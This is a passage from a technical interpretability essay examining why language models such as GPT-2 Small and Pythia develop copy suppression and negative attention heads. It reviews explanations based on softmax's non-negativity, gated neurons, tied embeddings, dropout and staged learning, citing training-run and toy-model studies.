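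Evidence from an existing model also supports this explanation. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) compared the attention weights of a Llama model with those of a Differential Transformer. The weights matched better when the researchers ignored the signs of the differential weights, so the two models are more similar in which words they attend to than in whether they add or subtract them. The paper's method keeps the pretrained model's attention and subtracts in the OV circuit. Similarly, GPT-2 Small's name movers and negative name movers attend to names in the same way but write with opposite signs.

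Negative weights are not always useful, however. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) reports that transformers still train effectively when some attention weights are negative. But *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes softmax's success to the combination of making scores positive and having them add up to one. In the Backpack experiments, Cog weights did slightly worse than softmax, at 24.72, and unrestricted weights did much worse, at 26.67. An architecture can therefore make a combined solution possible without making it easy to learn. If each Cog head turns out to do only one job, difficult training could be the reason.

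### Plain neurons and gated neurons

MLP neurons are similarly restricted in some models but not in others. An OPT neuron uses ReLU, so it can't raise a token in one text and lower it in another. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU whose output can fall below zero, to about −0.17 at the lowest, when the input is negative.

Suppose a GELU neuron raises "love" by 1 for each unit of activation. It can add 2, but it can subtract at most 0.17. Making its output vector about 12 times as long would let it subtract 2, but then an input of 2 would raise "love" by about 23. The neuron could both add 2 and subtract 2 as needed only if its inputs stayed within a narrow range near zero.

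GELU's small negative region still matters to some models. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes an experiment that blocked only the negative inputs to a small group of neurons. This damaged the model's grammar and its predictions far more than the same change to randomly chosen neurons. GELU neurons are therefore only approximately one-signed. However, the experiment doesn't show a neuron that promotes a token in one text and strongly suppresses it in another.

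Most recent open models, including the Llama family, use gated neurons, which avoid the restriction altogether. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that these neurons compare the stream with two directions instead of one. In the common SwiGLU version,

activation = Swish(gate input) × linear input

Swish is another smooth version of ReLU. If the gate input is 2, Swish gives 1.76. Multiplying that by a linear input of 1.14 gives an activation of about 2, and multiplying it by −1.14 gives about −2. A single gated neuron can therefore add 2 to "love" in one text and subtract 2 in another, which a single softmax head could not do.

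Gerstner and Schütze describe a class of neurons that could work this way. In their illustration, the gate detects that the model is predicting "review", and the linear input detects whether the model expects a verb. The neuron strengthens "review" if a verb is likely and weakens it if a verb is unlikely. They call these proportional change neurons and give examples of them, and of five other classes, from trained models. However, they classify each neuron by the angles between its weight vectors, so the class shows what a neuron is set up to do but not how often it uses both signs on real text.

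If the sign argument is right that non-negative attention is an important reason for separate suppressing heads, models with gated neurons should rely less on those heads, because their MLP layers can make corrections of either sign. Llama 2 has gated neurons, and its weaker copy suppression heads fit this prediction. But the support is weak, because the Llama 2 models are also far larger and have many more heads, and McDougall and colleagues attribute the difference to that.

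Gated neurons also can't easily replace a head like L10H7. Each neuron writes along only one direction, so it can strengthen or weaken only a fixed set of tokens. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and more than 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so one layer can't give every token its own neuron. The network could use combinations of neurons, but a single OV matrix already lets a head lower the logit of whichever word it attends to, because the head takes the word's identity from the text.

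### A correction has to come after the error

A transformer has no loops within a single prediction, so a head can't read its own output and revise it. A component that responds to a prediction must come after the components that made the prediction. This kind of correction therefore requires a second part, although one well-designed head could avoid making the error in the first place.

The exact order depends on the model. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP reads the stream after that layer's attention heads have written to it, so it can correct their output within the same layer, while another head can do so only from the next layer on. In Pythia, a layer's heads and MLP read the same input in parallel, so only later layers can correct what either one writes. In both designs, a head in the first layer can't perform copy suppression on a prediction made by other heads, because no earlier head has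 written to the stream.

This fits a broader idea called iterative refinement, in which each layer slightly improves a running estimate instead of computing a new one. McDougall and colleagues trace it to Greff and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017 for older architectures that also carry information forward from step to step. Researchers have since found that the intermediate layers of transformers hold partial versions of the final prediction. McDougall and colleagues note that nobody had connected this work to negative heads.

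If an early estimate is rough, later layers will need to raise some words and lower others. A flexible component could do both, raising "love" when the estimate is too low and lowering it when it is too high. A softmax head can't readily do both, so training may assign the upward and downward corrections to different heads. Refinement and non-negative attention would then explain more together than either does alone, because refinement creates the need for downward corrections in later layers and the sign restriction makes it likely that particular heads will specialise in them.

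But a part can need to come later without suppressing anything. A later copying head can simply add less, as backup heads do. The order of layers also doesn't explain why earlier heads copy too strongly. That excess and the later suppression both depend on the loss and on what the earlier heads can distinguish.

### Two accidents of design: tied embeddings and dropout

Suppressing heads might also be a response to particular design choices in GPT-2. One is its use of a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings), which makes each token predict its own repetition. If we ignore position and the final rescaling, the current token's embedding contributes

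score of token u after token t = (embedding of t) · (embedding of u)

A model with no layers between tied embeddings can't represent the real frequencies of word pairs. It scores each possible next token by the dot product of that token's embedding with the current token's embedding. The current token's score for following itself is therefore the squared length of its embedding, which is always positive. The scores are also symmetrical. If the embedding of "New" raises "York", the embedding of "York" raises "New" by the same amount, although "York New" is much less common than "New York".

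One reason McDougall and colleagues suggest for negative heads is that they undo the self-prediction, but that task wouldn't require a late attention head. The false prediction is in the residual stream from the start, and the information needed to remove it is at the same position, so the first MLP layer could remove it. Neurons like OPT's "weather" detector are well suited to this. Many other components before layer 10 could also have removed the unwanted prediction.

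Tied embeddings might also help a copy suppression head form in another way. L10H7 has to match a predicted word in the current stream with the same word earlier in the text. This match may be easier to learn if predictions and input words use related vectors. In a model with separate matrices, the head must learn how one set of vectors corresponds to the other. This could explain why copy suppression is weaker in Pythia but still present. It is only a possibility, because even in GPT-2 the first MLP layer changes how the stream represents an input word.

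Dropout is the other possible cause. When applied to attention weights during training, it can remove a head's connection to "love" entirely. Training therefore favors networks in which later components compensate for missing ones. McDougall and colleagues don't explain why dropout might produce negative heads, but one plausible reason is that a suppressing head subtracts less when a copying head stops contributing, which makes the final score less dependent on any one copying head.

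However, a simplified calculation suggests that dropout would favour other solutions. Suppose the network needs to add 3 to a word's logit, and dropout independently removes each head's connection to the word 10% of the time.

| Arrangement | How often the total is exactly 3 | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Two copying heads, each adding 1.5 | 81% | 1.5 too low in 18% of cases |
| One copying head adding 3, and a later one that adds 3 only if the first has not | 99% | 3 too low in 1% of cases |
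| Two copying heads, each adding 3, and a later head that subtracts 3 if both have written | 91% | 3 too high in 8% of cases |

The total is right more often with the suppressing head than with two simple copiers, but the errors are large when the suppressing head fails. By squared error, the third arrangement is worse than the first. A later copying head that fills in only when needed does much better than either. Dropout is therefore a more convincing explanation for backup heads than for negative heads.

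Pythia has copy suppression without tied embeddings or dropout, so neither is necessary for it. Comparing Pythia with GPT-2 doesn't show how much each contributes to GPT-2's stronger suppression, because Pythia lacks both and differs from GPT-2 in other ways. Tied embeddings and dropout may strengthen suppressing heads, but it's reasonable to look elsewhere for the main reason these heads exist.

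### Does training favour separate parts for their own sake?

The third explanation has a strong form and a weaker one. The strong form is that gradient descent tends to produce modular networks, in which each part has one job, even when a combined part would work as well and be as easy to learn. The weaker form is that separate parts are often the easiest solution to learn because of how transformers work.

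The usual training objective doesn't reward modularity. Cross-entropy depends only on the final probabilities, so it is the same for a head that adds 1 as for a pair that adds 3 and subtracts 2. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks the weights and tends to work against opposing parts. As a rough illustration, suppose weight decay penalises the square of each head's effect. The penalty is then 9 + 4 = 13 for the pair and 1 for the single head. If two heads were always active together and only had to add 1 between them, the penalty would be smallest with each adding 0.5, so the suppressing head would become a second copying head.

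This gives some reason to think that a lasting pair of opposing heads does something that a single head with the same average effect would not. In the earlier example, where the right amount was 3 in some texts and 1 in others, the suppressing head survives because it acts in only one kind of text. Even there, weight decay would favour two promoting heads that add 1 and 2, for a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5. If the network learns 3 and −2 instead, it is probably because the suppressing head's cue is easier to detect or because the copying head was already strong when the second head formed, and neither reason requires a preference for modularity. The example is crude, since weight decay acts on a head's weights and not on its effect, and a small change in the weights can sometimes produce a large effect.

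The evidence from trained models also favours the weaker form, in which a network separates functions only when combining them is difficult. OPT's neurons combine promotion and suppression when both nearly always help after the same word. In GPT-2 Medium, one head both steers the name movers and suppresses names directly. McDougall and colleagues suggest that larger models spread each behaviour over more heads, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give each part one job.

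However, the weaker form is compatible with many outcomes, because we can call almost any solution easy after training has found it. We could test it by making the combined solution easier and seeing whether the separation shrinks. Cog Attention comes closest to this test, since it lets one head copy and delete with the same OV matrix. If its heads regularly did both on ordinary text, that would support the view that softmax was keeping the jobs separate. If they still specialised, and were no harder to train than ordinary heads, the case for a real preference for modularity would be stronger. Lv and colleagues' example of a head that only deletes isn't enough to decide between these views, because it covers one head on one task.

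## Does promotion come before suppression in training?

The three explanations give different reasons why training builds a suppressing head, but all imply that promotion comes first. If the head corrects overconfident copying, suppressing a word helps only once some part of the network overpredicts it. If the head cleans up spill-over, there is nothing to clean up until another head promotes "prisons" and raises its neighbours too. The third explanation also implies that the copying heads should keep most of their strength while a new head supplies the correction.

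Evidence that copying comes first would therefore fit all three. A suppressing head that formed before any copying head would contradict every version of them except the idea that negative heads begin by deleting leftover embeddings. Tied embeddings give that kind of suppression something to correct from the first step.

### Why the loss rewards promotion first

Suppose an untrained model gives each of GPT-2 Small's 50,257 tokens the same probability, about 0.00002. The gradient for a token's logit is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Gradient descent therefore pushes the correct token's logit up with a strength of almost 1 and each wrong token's logit down with a strength of about 0.00002. The downward pushes add up to the same strength as the upward one, but they are spread over 50,256 tokens.

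Averaged over many texts, the downward push on a token still can't exceed the average probability the model gives it. Suppose a recently mentioned name comes next 2% of the time in some set of contexts. The untrained model gives it a probability of 0.002%, so training pushes its logit up with a strength of about 0.02. If copying heads then raise the average probability to 5%, training pushes the logit down with a strength of 0.03, about 1,500 times the strongest downward push possible at the start.

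This argument applies only to lowering the logits of particular tokens. A component that lowers thousands of rare tokens at once gets a strong gradient from the beginning, but it is in effect promoting the common ones. The argument also concerns logits, whereas training changes weights. Most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean slow learning. But the weights that would lower "love" after "love and" also affect other tokens, and the much larger errors on those tokens would probably determine how the weights change.

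### Pythia models first prefer the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin followed Pythia models through training on the indirect object task, where "Mary" is the correct name and "John" the repeated one. At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), they measured forced-choice accuracy, the share of sentences in which the correct name has a higher logit than the repeated one. Guessing would give 0.5. The 160-million-parameter model starts near 0.5, falls to 0.317 at step 2,000 of 143,000, and later gets nearly every sentence right. The 410-million and 1-billion models fall to 0.293 and 0.363. They call each model's lowest accuracy its floor.

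The 160M model's predictions on ordinary text improve throughout this period. Its loss on a fixed sample falls from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the floor and 2.96 at step 3,000.

At the 160M floor, the repeated name gets an average probability of only 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for the correct name, and in 98.7% of sentences the top prediction is neither. This fits the version of the first explanation in which negative heads form to undo naive copying, since such a head would already be useful on these sentences. It fits less well with the version in which they form to reduce near-certain predictions, because these sentences have none. The evidence is only suggestive, because the suppressing head may have formed in response to other texts in which copying produced much more confident predictions.

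The dip recurred in nine more 160M models with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. All nine fell below chance, to an average of 0.277. *Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 workshop version of the study, reports the dip in 15 runs across two model families. The dip also appears with new names, hand-written sentences and two-token names.

Simply copying names from the context would produce this error, since "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. Dahiya and Blondin checked whether the model also gives a name an extra boost for appearing twice, beyond the separate effects of the two mentions. They compared the name's logit when it appeared in neither position, in one, or in both. At 160M, the two mentions together raised the logit by about 1.05 less than the sum of their separate effects, so there was no extra boost.

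The model has information about the repetition during the dip. According to *Detection Without Suppression*, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream at the second "John" can tell repeated names from new ones with 99% accuracy. But a similar classifier reaches about 89% in a randomly initialised model, so the result shows little about what the network learned in training. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

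To find the cause of the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose removal helped the correct name. They then tested the chosen heads on sentences with different names and wording, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. The logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's) rose by 0.80 at 160M, 0.29 at 410M and 0.38 at 1B. At 160M, none of 200 other sets of heads with similar attention and outputs raised it nearly as much. In a second 160M model that they trained themselves, the best of the 200 sets nearly matched the chosen one, so the evidence for the chosen heads is weaker there.

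A further experiment shows that the heads were copying. Dahiya and Blondin substituted another name only in the information that the heads read from the first mention of "John". At the 160M floor, this lowered the logit of "John" by 2.03 and raised that of the other name by 2.26.

### The suppressing head becomes active later

At the end of training, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and picked the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. They then examined that head at earlier checkpoints. Their results for the 160M model are below.

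| Training step | 1,000 | 2,000 (floor) | 3,000 | 5,000 | 143,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's attention to the second "John" | 2.1% | 0.9% | 84.9% | 69.2% | 93.4% |
| Head's direct effect on "John" | −0.02 | −0.03 | −1.34 | −4.59 | −6.22 |

The head does almost nothing when the model is most often wrong, but a thousand steps later it gives most of its attention to the repeated name. In the 410M model, attention to that name rises from 6% to 72% over a similar interval. Dahiya and Blondin measured the 1B model at only two points, and found 1.4% when the model was most often wrong and 53% at the end of training.

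They then tested whether what the head learns later would have helped earlier. They copied the head's weights from the finished model into the same head at the floor, left every other weight unchanged, and ran the early model normally.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| After the transplant | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| At the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
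| Share of the gap closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 0.687 | 0.893 | 0.810 |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead closed −5%, 11% and 6% of the gap, so mature weights alone don't explain the improvement. Dahiya and Blondin also multiplied the early head's output by 16 at the 160M floor, but accuracy rose only to 0.363, which suggests that the early head was not just a weak version of the later one. Transplanting one head didn't close the whole gap. At 410M, adding the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name brought the share closed to 88%.

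The transplant shows that the residual stream at the floor already contained enough information for a suppressing head to work, and that the model lacked the head's own weights. It doesn't show whether copying had to develop before suppression could, because the copying heads were already active at the floor. A transplant into a checkpoint from before copying began would be more informative.

The way Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads also favours the order they found. They picked the copying heads for the harm they did at the floor and the suppressing head for its usefulness at the end. Another head could have suppressed the repeated name earlier and then stopped, and tracing only the final suppressing head back through training would miss it. A comparison of larger sets of heads in the 160M model they trained themselves has the same weakness. There, the copying heads were reliably harmful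 at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested, and the suppressing heads were reliably helpful only from step 6,000.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by scoring heads separately at every checkpoint. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, name movers emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, though at varying speeds and strengths. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so this range is roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000. It includes the floor and the start of recovery in the 160M and 410M models.

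The two studies are compatible, but together they support a narrower claim than "copying first, suppression second". Copying does harm before the finished model's main suppressing head becomes active, and the delay may be only one or two thousand steps out of 143,000. Tigges and colleagues scored only heads in the circuit that performs the task, and they warn that circuits found when the model performs poorly are generally not meaningful, so their scores can't settle whether other heads suppressed the name sooner.

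### GPT-2, OLMo and other tasks

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two GPT-2 Small models trained by researchers at Stanford. At step 1,500, both models preferred the repeated name. Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output on a matching sentence without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the head that would later become the main suppressor changed it by only about 0.002. By the end of training, replacing the MLP output lowered the logit difference by more than 4 in each model, and replacing the head lowered it by 1.93 and 1.51. The order was the same in both models even though the main suppressing head was L10H10 in one and L10H7 in the other.

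These GPT-2 models have tied embeddings, which makes them a good place to look for a head that starts by deleting leftover embeddings. But Dahiya and Blondin measured only the difference between the two names. A head that lowered the current token, "to", would have had almost no effect on that difference, so the result can't rule out that a head started this way.

The evidence for OLMo-1B, an open model from a third family, is less specific because it doesn't identify any copying or suppressing heads. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with the stream from a sentence in which no name repeats. This improved the logit difference by 0.045 at an early checkpoint and lowered it by 5.14 at the end of training. The corresponding changes in Pythia 160M were an improvement of 0.95 and a fall of 4.12. In both models, information at the second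 mention is harmful at first but later becomes essential.

A related pattern appears in Pythia on a factual recall task. The prompt contains the capitals of two countries, and the correct completion is the first capital again, so the second capital competes with the right answer. Accuracy falls from 0.567 at step 512 to 0.083 at step 3,000, then recovers to 0.917. The head that later suppresses the wrong capital has almost no effect during the dip. Dahiya and Blondin found no reversal on subject-verb agreement, so the pattern doesn't extend to every task with a competing wrong word.

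### Does the head respond to a prediction or to repetition?

If a suppression head attends to whatever the model is predicting, it has nothing to suppress until another component makes a prediction. But a head that attends to any repeated name could in principle learn to suppress that name before copying heads exist. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small responds to predictions, but the evidence for the Pythia heads is mixed.

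Tigges and colleagues report that copy suppression heads in Pythia help on the indirect object task by lowering the model's prediction of the wrong name. The model already strongly predicts both names before these heads act, and the heads lower the one that occurs more often. A head could do this without detecting repetition. Suppose "John" occurs twice and the other name once. If the model predicts both names equally and the head attends equally to every matching word, "John" gets two-thirds of the attention.

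However, this can't fully explain the main suppressing head in the 160M model, which gives 93% of its attention to the second "John". If the head only matched predictions to words, each mention would get at most half. The head must therefore use something that distinguishes the second mention from the first, which could be that the name is a repeat or just that the second mention is more recent. At 410M and 1B, the second mention gets 34% and 53%, which is closer to what simple matching would produce.

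Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the first MLP layer's output in the finished models with its output on a sentence without a repeated name, then measured the head's attention. Attention to the second mention fell from 93% to 68% at 160M, from 34% to 16% at 410M and from 53% to 28% at 1B. None of this effect passed directly from the MLP layer to the head, so components in between must carry it. But the replacement could reduce the model's prediction of "John" as well as its information about the repetition, so the result fits either kind of head.

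A cleaner test would disable the copying heads in a finished Pythia model, leave the sentence unchanged, and see whether the suppressing head still attends to the second "John". If it does, suppression could have come first. The loss would still favour learning copying first, because lowering the probability of "John" brings almost no benefit until the network predicts "John" too strongly.

### Theories of staged learning

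Dahiya and Blondin say their analysis doesn't explain why training develops copying first. They suggest that suppression may become useful only after copying has made the repeated name a candidate, or that the training data may determine the order.

The first suggestion fits a broader idea called staged learning, in which gradient descent acquires the parts of a network one after another, with periods of little progress between them. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a component's strength is the product of two weights, much as a head's effect depends on both where it attends and what it writes. If both weights start near zero, each has a tiny gradient, because the other weight multiplies it. When the two weights are equal and the loss is half the squared error, the strength w grows according to

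rate of change of w = 2w(s − w)

where s is the strength that fits the data. At first, w grows almost exponentially, and it grows faster when s is larger. Suppose one component should reach a strength of 3 and another, independent of it, should reach 1, and both start at 0.0001. The stronger one is halfway there after about 1.7 units of time and the weaker one after about 4.6. When the stronger one is halfway, the weaker one has reached only 0.3% of its final strength. Both improve from the start, but an observer would see them appear one at a time.

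A head that suppresses predictions should develop even later. Its effect depends on how strongly copying heads predict a word, how well its QK circuit matches that prediction, and how strongly it writes against the word. If we treat the effect as the product of these three factors, neither of the head's circuits has a gradient while the copying heads predict nothing. This is a simplification, because an untrained head spreads its attention over every word and could start to learn what to write before it learns where to attend.

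Researchers have proved that some simplified transformers learn their parts in a set order. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer transformer without MLP layers that has to learn both a simple rule, which is to output the item two places before the current one, and a task that requires an induction head. The model partly learns the simple rule, then makes little progress on the induction head until it emerges abruptly, and finally converges on both. They attribute the delay partly to the output depending on the induction head through products of more parameters than the simple rule involves, which grow slowly from small values. Each task's share of the target also affects how fast the model learns it.

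*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies an even simpler model with two attention heads. It proves that the model's weights can change in only 19 independent ways during training, and its experiments show that just three of these are needed to form an induction head. It also proves that when only those three can change, they always emerge in the same order. The proofs assume that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the whole data distribution, and that the loss is squared error instead of cross-entropy.

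Neither result covers a component that corrects another. In the model that Wang, Yu and colleagues analysed, the two tasks have separate outputs, so neither mechanism can undo the other's effect. Muşat and colleagues studied three cooperating parts in a simplified model that stores each layer's output separately. The third explanation depends on layers adding their outputs to a shared stream, which this model does not do. It is reasonable to expect a copying head and a suppressing head to emerge in stages too, but for language models this is still conjecture.

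The training data could produce the same order without any dependence between the heads. Tigges and colleagues found that models of very different sizes learn their tasks after similar amounts of text. They take this as support for the hypothesis that models learn skills in order of how often those skills are needed in the training text. Models would then learn copying first, because it helps in most texts where words recur, while the correction helps only where copying goes wrong. Dahiya and Blondin note that telling the two explanations apart would require changing the data or interfering with copying during training.

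### Why the two parts need not merge

Staged learning could explain how a network comes to have two opposing heads, but not why it keeps them. It keeps them partly because the loss depends only on their combined output. Suppose a copying head adds an amount a to a word's logit, a suppressing head subtracts an amount b, both are always active together, and the correct total is 1. If the heads start at a = 3 and b = 0, and gradient descent adjusts a and b directly, each step lowers a and raises b by the same amount until a = 2 and b = 1. The gradient is then zero, so gradient descent doesn't move the pair towards a single head that adds 1.

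Real heads are less likely to divide the correction so evenly. If each strength is a product of two equal weights, as in the staged learning example, gradient descent keeps a × b constant instead of a + b. A suppressing head that starts at 0.0001 grows to only about 0.0003, while the copying head falls from 3 to almost exactly 1. If the suppressing head has already reached 1 when the copying head is at 3, both heads remain, with final strengths of about 1.30 and 2.30 respectively.

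These results are exact for the two small models. They imply that if an established copying head is wrong everywhere, training will mostly correct it before a new head can grow. A suppressing head probably needs some texts where copying is too strong and others where the copying head is still right in order to start growing. Once it has grown, the loss creates no pressure to remove it.

Weight decay pushes towards merging, but slowly. Dahiya and Blondin trained a small model with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.01. At those settings, if the learning rate stayed constant, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by about a quarter over 100,000 steps.

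In Pythia, however, the copying heads change as training continues. After the 160M model recovers, the heads that did harm at the floor do much less harm and eventually help. Some of this change could come from the rest of the network, since copying "John" does less harm once another head suppresses it. But one of these heads, L4H6, also seems to have changed its own behaviour. Tigges and colleagues found that a head with the same label in Pythia 160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, close to the floor, and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. This counts against the simplest form of the third explanation, in which training adds a correction because it can't easily change an established copying head.

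The division of labour persists even as the heads that carry it out change. In every model Tigges and colleagues tested, name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the task after the circuit had formed, even as individual heads took up and lost these roles. This suggests that the division continues to help reduce the loss, since a mere leftover from the order in which the heads formed should have faded as those heads changed. However, the 70% figure combines both roles, so it could hide a shift from one to the other.

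## Do small models and altered training runs support any explanation?

Pythia's training history shows when copying and suppression appear, but not what would happen if copying were more reliable or if one head could both add and subtract. Experiments on small models and training runs with an altered loss come closer to answering that.

### Letter sequences

In one informal experiment, a researcher trained transformers with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters on sequences of 24 letters. Each sequence was a random block of six letters repeated four times, so every letter after the sixth was predictable. The models had one or two layers of four attention heads and no MLP layers. One of the one-layer models had "smeared keys", which let a head match on the letter before the one it attends to, so an induction head could form in a single layer.

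All three finished models suppressed recent letters. In each, the direct path from embedding to unembedding lowered the logit of the current letter. In the model with smeared keys, two heads copied the letter due next. The other two, which the researcher called anti-induction heads, attended to the last few letters and lowered their logits. In the two-layer model, all the first-layer heads also seemed to suppress recent letters, though the researcher was less sure how that model worked.

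The letter frequencies don't support the idea that the models learned suppression directly from the data, without any copying to correct. The current letter comes next with a probability of 1/26, the same as a letter picked at random, and the four letters before it are no less likely. If a model starts by giving every letter a probability of 1/26, training therefore pushes it to lower the probabilities of recent letters only after something else has raised them.

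Suppression can reduce the loss when copying is imprecise. Suppose the copying heads raise the logits of all six letters in a block by 3. If the six letters are different, each gets a probability of 14%, although only one of them can come next. Lowering the logits of the three most recent letters by 3 raises the correct letter's probability to 24% and cuts the loss from 1.95 to 1.42. The trained models seem to have copied imprecisely. Perfect copying would give an average loss of 0.7 to 0.8, but the model with smeared keys had a loss of 1.24 and the two-layer model had a loss of 1.40. Strong weight decay may have contributed, because a head needs large weights to attend sharply to one position.

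This fits the version of the first explanation in which suppression undoes naive copying. The researcher published no training history, so we don't know whether the copying heads formed first. The frequencies suggest only that suppression was of little use until some copying existed.

Unlike L10H7, the suppressing heads in the model with smeared keys can't respond to what the copying heads predict, because both are in the same layer. They apply a fixed rule about recent letters, which fails on blocks such as AABBCC, where a letter follows itself. On these sequences the loss rose to 2.31 in both models. Only about 1 in 17,576 blocks has this form, so the rule still lowers the average loss, much as L10H7 helps on average while harming many individual predictions.

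The researcher guessed that eliminating wrong letters was worthwhile because the models had four heads for a choice among six letters, and that it would matter much less in a general-purpose model. Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small suggests that the ratio of heads to options isn't decisive. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads for 50,257 tokens, but once it has narrowed the choice to a few likely words, lowering the score of one can still help.

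### When one head has to serve several phrases

Another group of small models is used to test a limit that Elhage and colleagues described. A head in a one-layer model can't make "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely without also making "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind, but they didn't measure how much the errors add to the loss.

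A second head could subtract the wrong pairings by attending to the current word. The numbers here are invented.

| | "mind" after "keep … in" | "bay" after "keep … in" | "mind" after "keep … at" | "bay" after "keep … at" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head attending to "keep" | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Head attending to "in" or "at" | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The second head could instead raise the right pairings, adding 4 to "mind" after "in" and 4 to "bay" after "at", but it would do so in every sentence, including those without "keep". Suppose "mind" follows "at" or "in" only 0.1% of the time in such sentences, and the model gives it that probability. Raising its logit by 4 adds about 0.048 to the average loss, while lowering it by 4 adds only about 0.003. A head that acts in too many sentences therefore adds less loss by lowering unlikely words than by raising them. This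 is a reason to expect training to produce heads that subtract rather than add, even if no copying head is overconfident.

Researchers at Anthropic built a task around this limit, described in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens, with certain three-token patterns made more common. All the patterns began with the same token, as both phrases begin with "keep", but the correct third token depended on the second. When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads, and these heads raised some logits and lowered others.

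The researchers didn't know at first what algorithm the heads were using, but they worked it out for a model with two heads in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. In the example, the first head always attends to the current word, and raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current word and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, so the two cancel.

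The network needs the subtraction because softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among the words. Adding "keep" to a sentence can only draw a head's attention away from the other words, so it can switch off what the head writes about "in" but can't switch it on. To promote "mind" only when "keep" is present, the network combines a head that always promotes that word with a head that suppresses it unless "keep" is there. Two such heads can handle many patterns with zero loss, while the most obvious solution without subtraction would need a head for each pattern.

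Of the small models, this one supports the third explanation most clearly, because the opposing parts follow from additive outputs and softmax attention. It gives little support to the second, because the models had trivial embeddings, presumably with a separate dimension for each token, so overlap between token directions wasn't the problem. The researchers also became unsure whether superposition was the right description.

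But the trained models did not have one head for promotion and another for suppression. According to Anthropic, each head handled a subset of the patterns. Presumably each promoted the continuations of some patterns and cancelled those of others, so that promotion and suppression were separate for each token, as with the name movers and L10H7 on "Mary".

The constraint is also weaker in a deeper network. An earlier layer can record at the position of "in" that "keep" has appeared, and a later head or neuron can then promote "mind" only when both are present. The toy result shows that opposing heads can be a good solution in a one-layer model, but it's unclear how often the same problem arises in GPT-2 Small.

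### Cancelling and cooperating heads

If heads cancel one another because there are too few of them, adding heads should reduce the cancellation. Mathwin and colleagues tested something close to this in *Gated Attention Blocks* by training a one-layer model with four heads on five of Anthropic's patterns. Four patterns each ended up in a single head, meaning the model still ranked the right token first when the researchers removed any other head. The fifth pattern depended on all four heads.

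They then trained a block with eight heads to reproduce the original block's output. Each new head had gates that could stop it from attending to particular tokens, and a penalty discouraged several heads from attending to the same token from the same position. In the new block, every pattern had its own head, and none depended on interference between heads.

So the original cancellation wasn't essential to the task. But the researchers added heads and penalised overlap at the same time, so the result doesn't show that extra heads alone would be enough. They also didn't work out how the original heads encoded the fifth pattern, and in some of their models the attention didn't match the simple mechanism they expected.

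Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, studied a task that two heads can solve mostly by adding their outputs. Each sequence contains two signal tokens, each numbered from 1 to 4, among irrelevant ones. A one-layer model has to name the pair at the end of the sequence. There are ten possible pairs, since the same signal can appear twice.

The two heads learned to prioritize tokens in opposite orders. The first attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second attended to 1 if it was present, otherwise to 4, then 3, then 2. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which means 2 is absent, so it raises the pairs that combine 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which means 1 is absent, so it raises the pairs that combine 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The pair of 3 and 4 is the only one that both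 heads raise.

The tiny language model that completes ACETYLCHOLINE also finds the right token mainly through agreement between its two heads. One head slightly raises some wrong answers that the other strongly lowers, perhaps as a correction. But since the heads mostly agree, having two heads that add to a shared sum doesn't by itself produce a promoter and a suppressor.

A single head with at least four dimensions could have solved the task, but when the model had two heads of that size, training spread the work over both. This counts against the strong form of the third explanation, in which training favors solutions where each part has its own job. One of the researchers later came to think that spreading a task over several heads isn't enough to count as superposition, so the result is weak evidence for or against the second explanation.

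### Training without a reward for induction

The small models may leave out whatever matters most in language. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on a modified loss. Their method, HAPAX, leaves out of the loss any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "New York" has occurred once, a later "York" after "New" doesn't count towards the loss, though it stays in the model's input.

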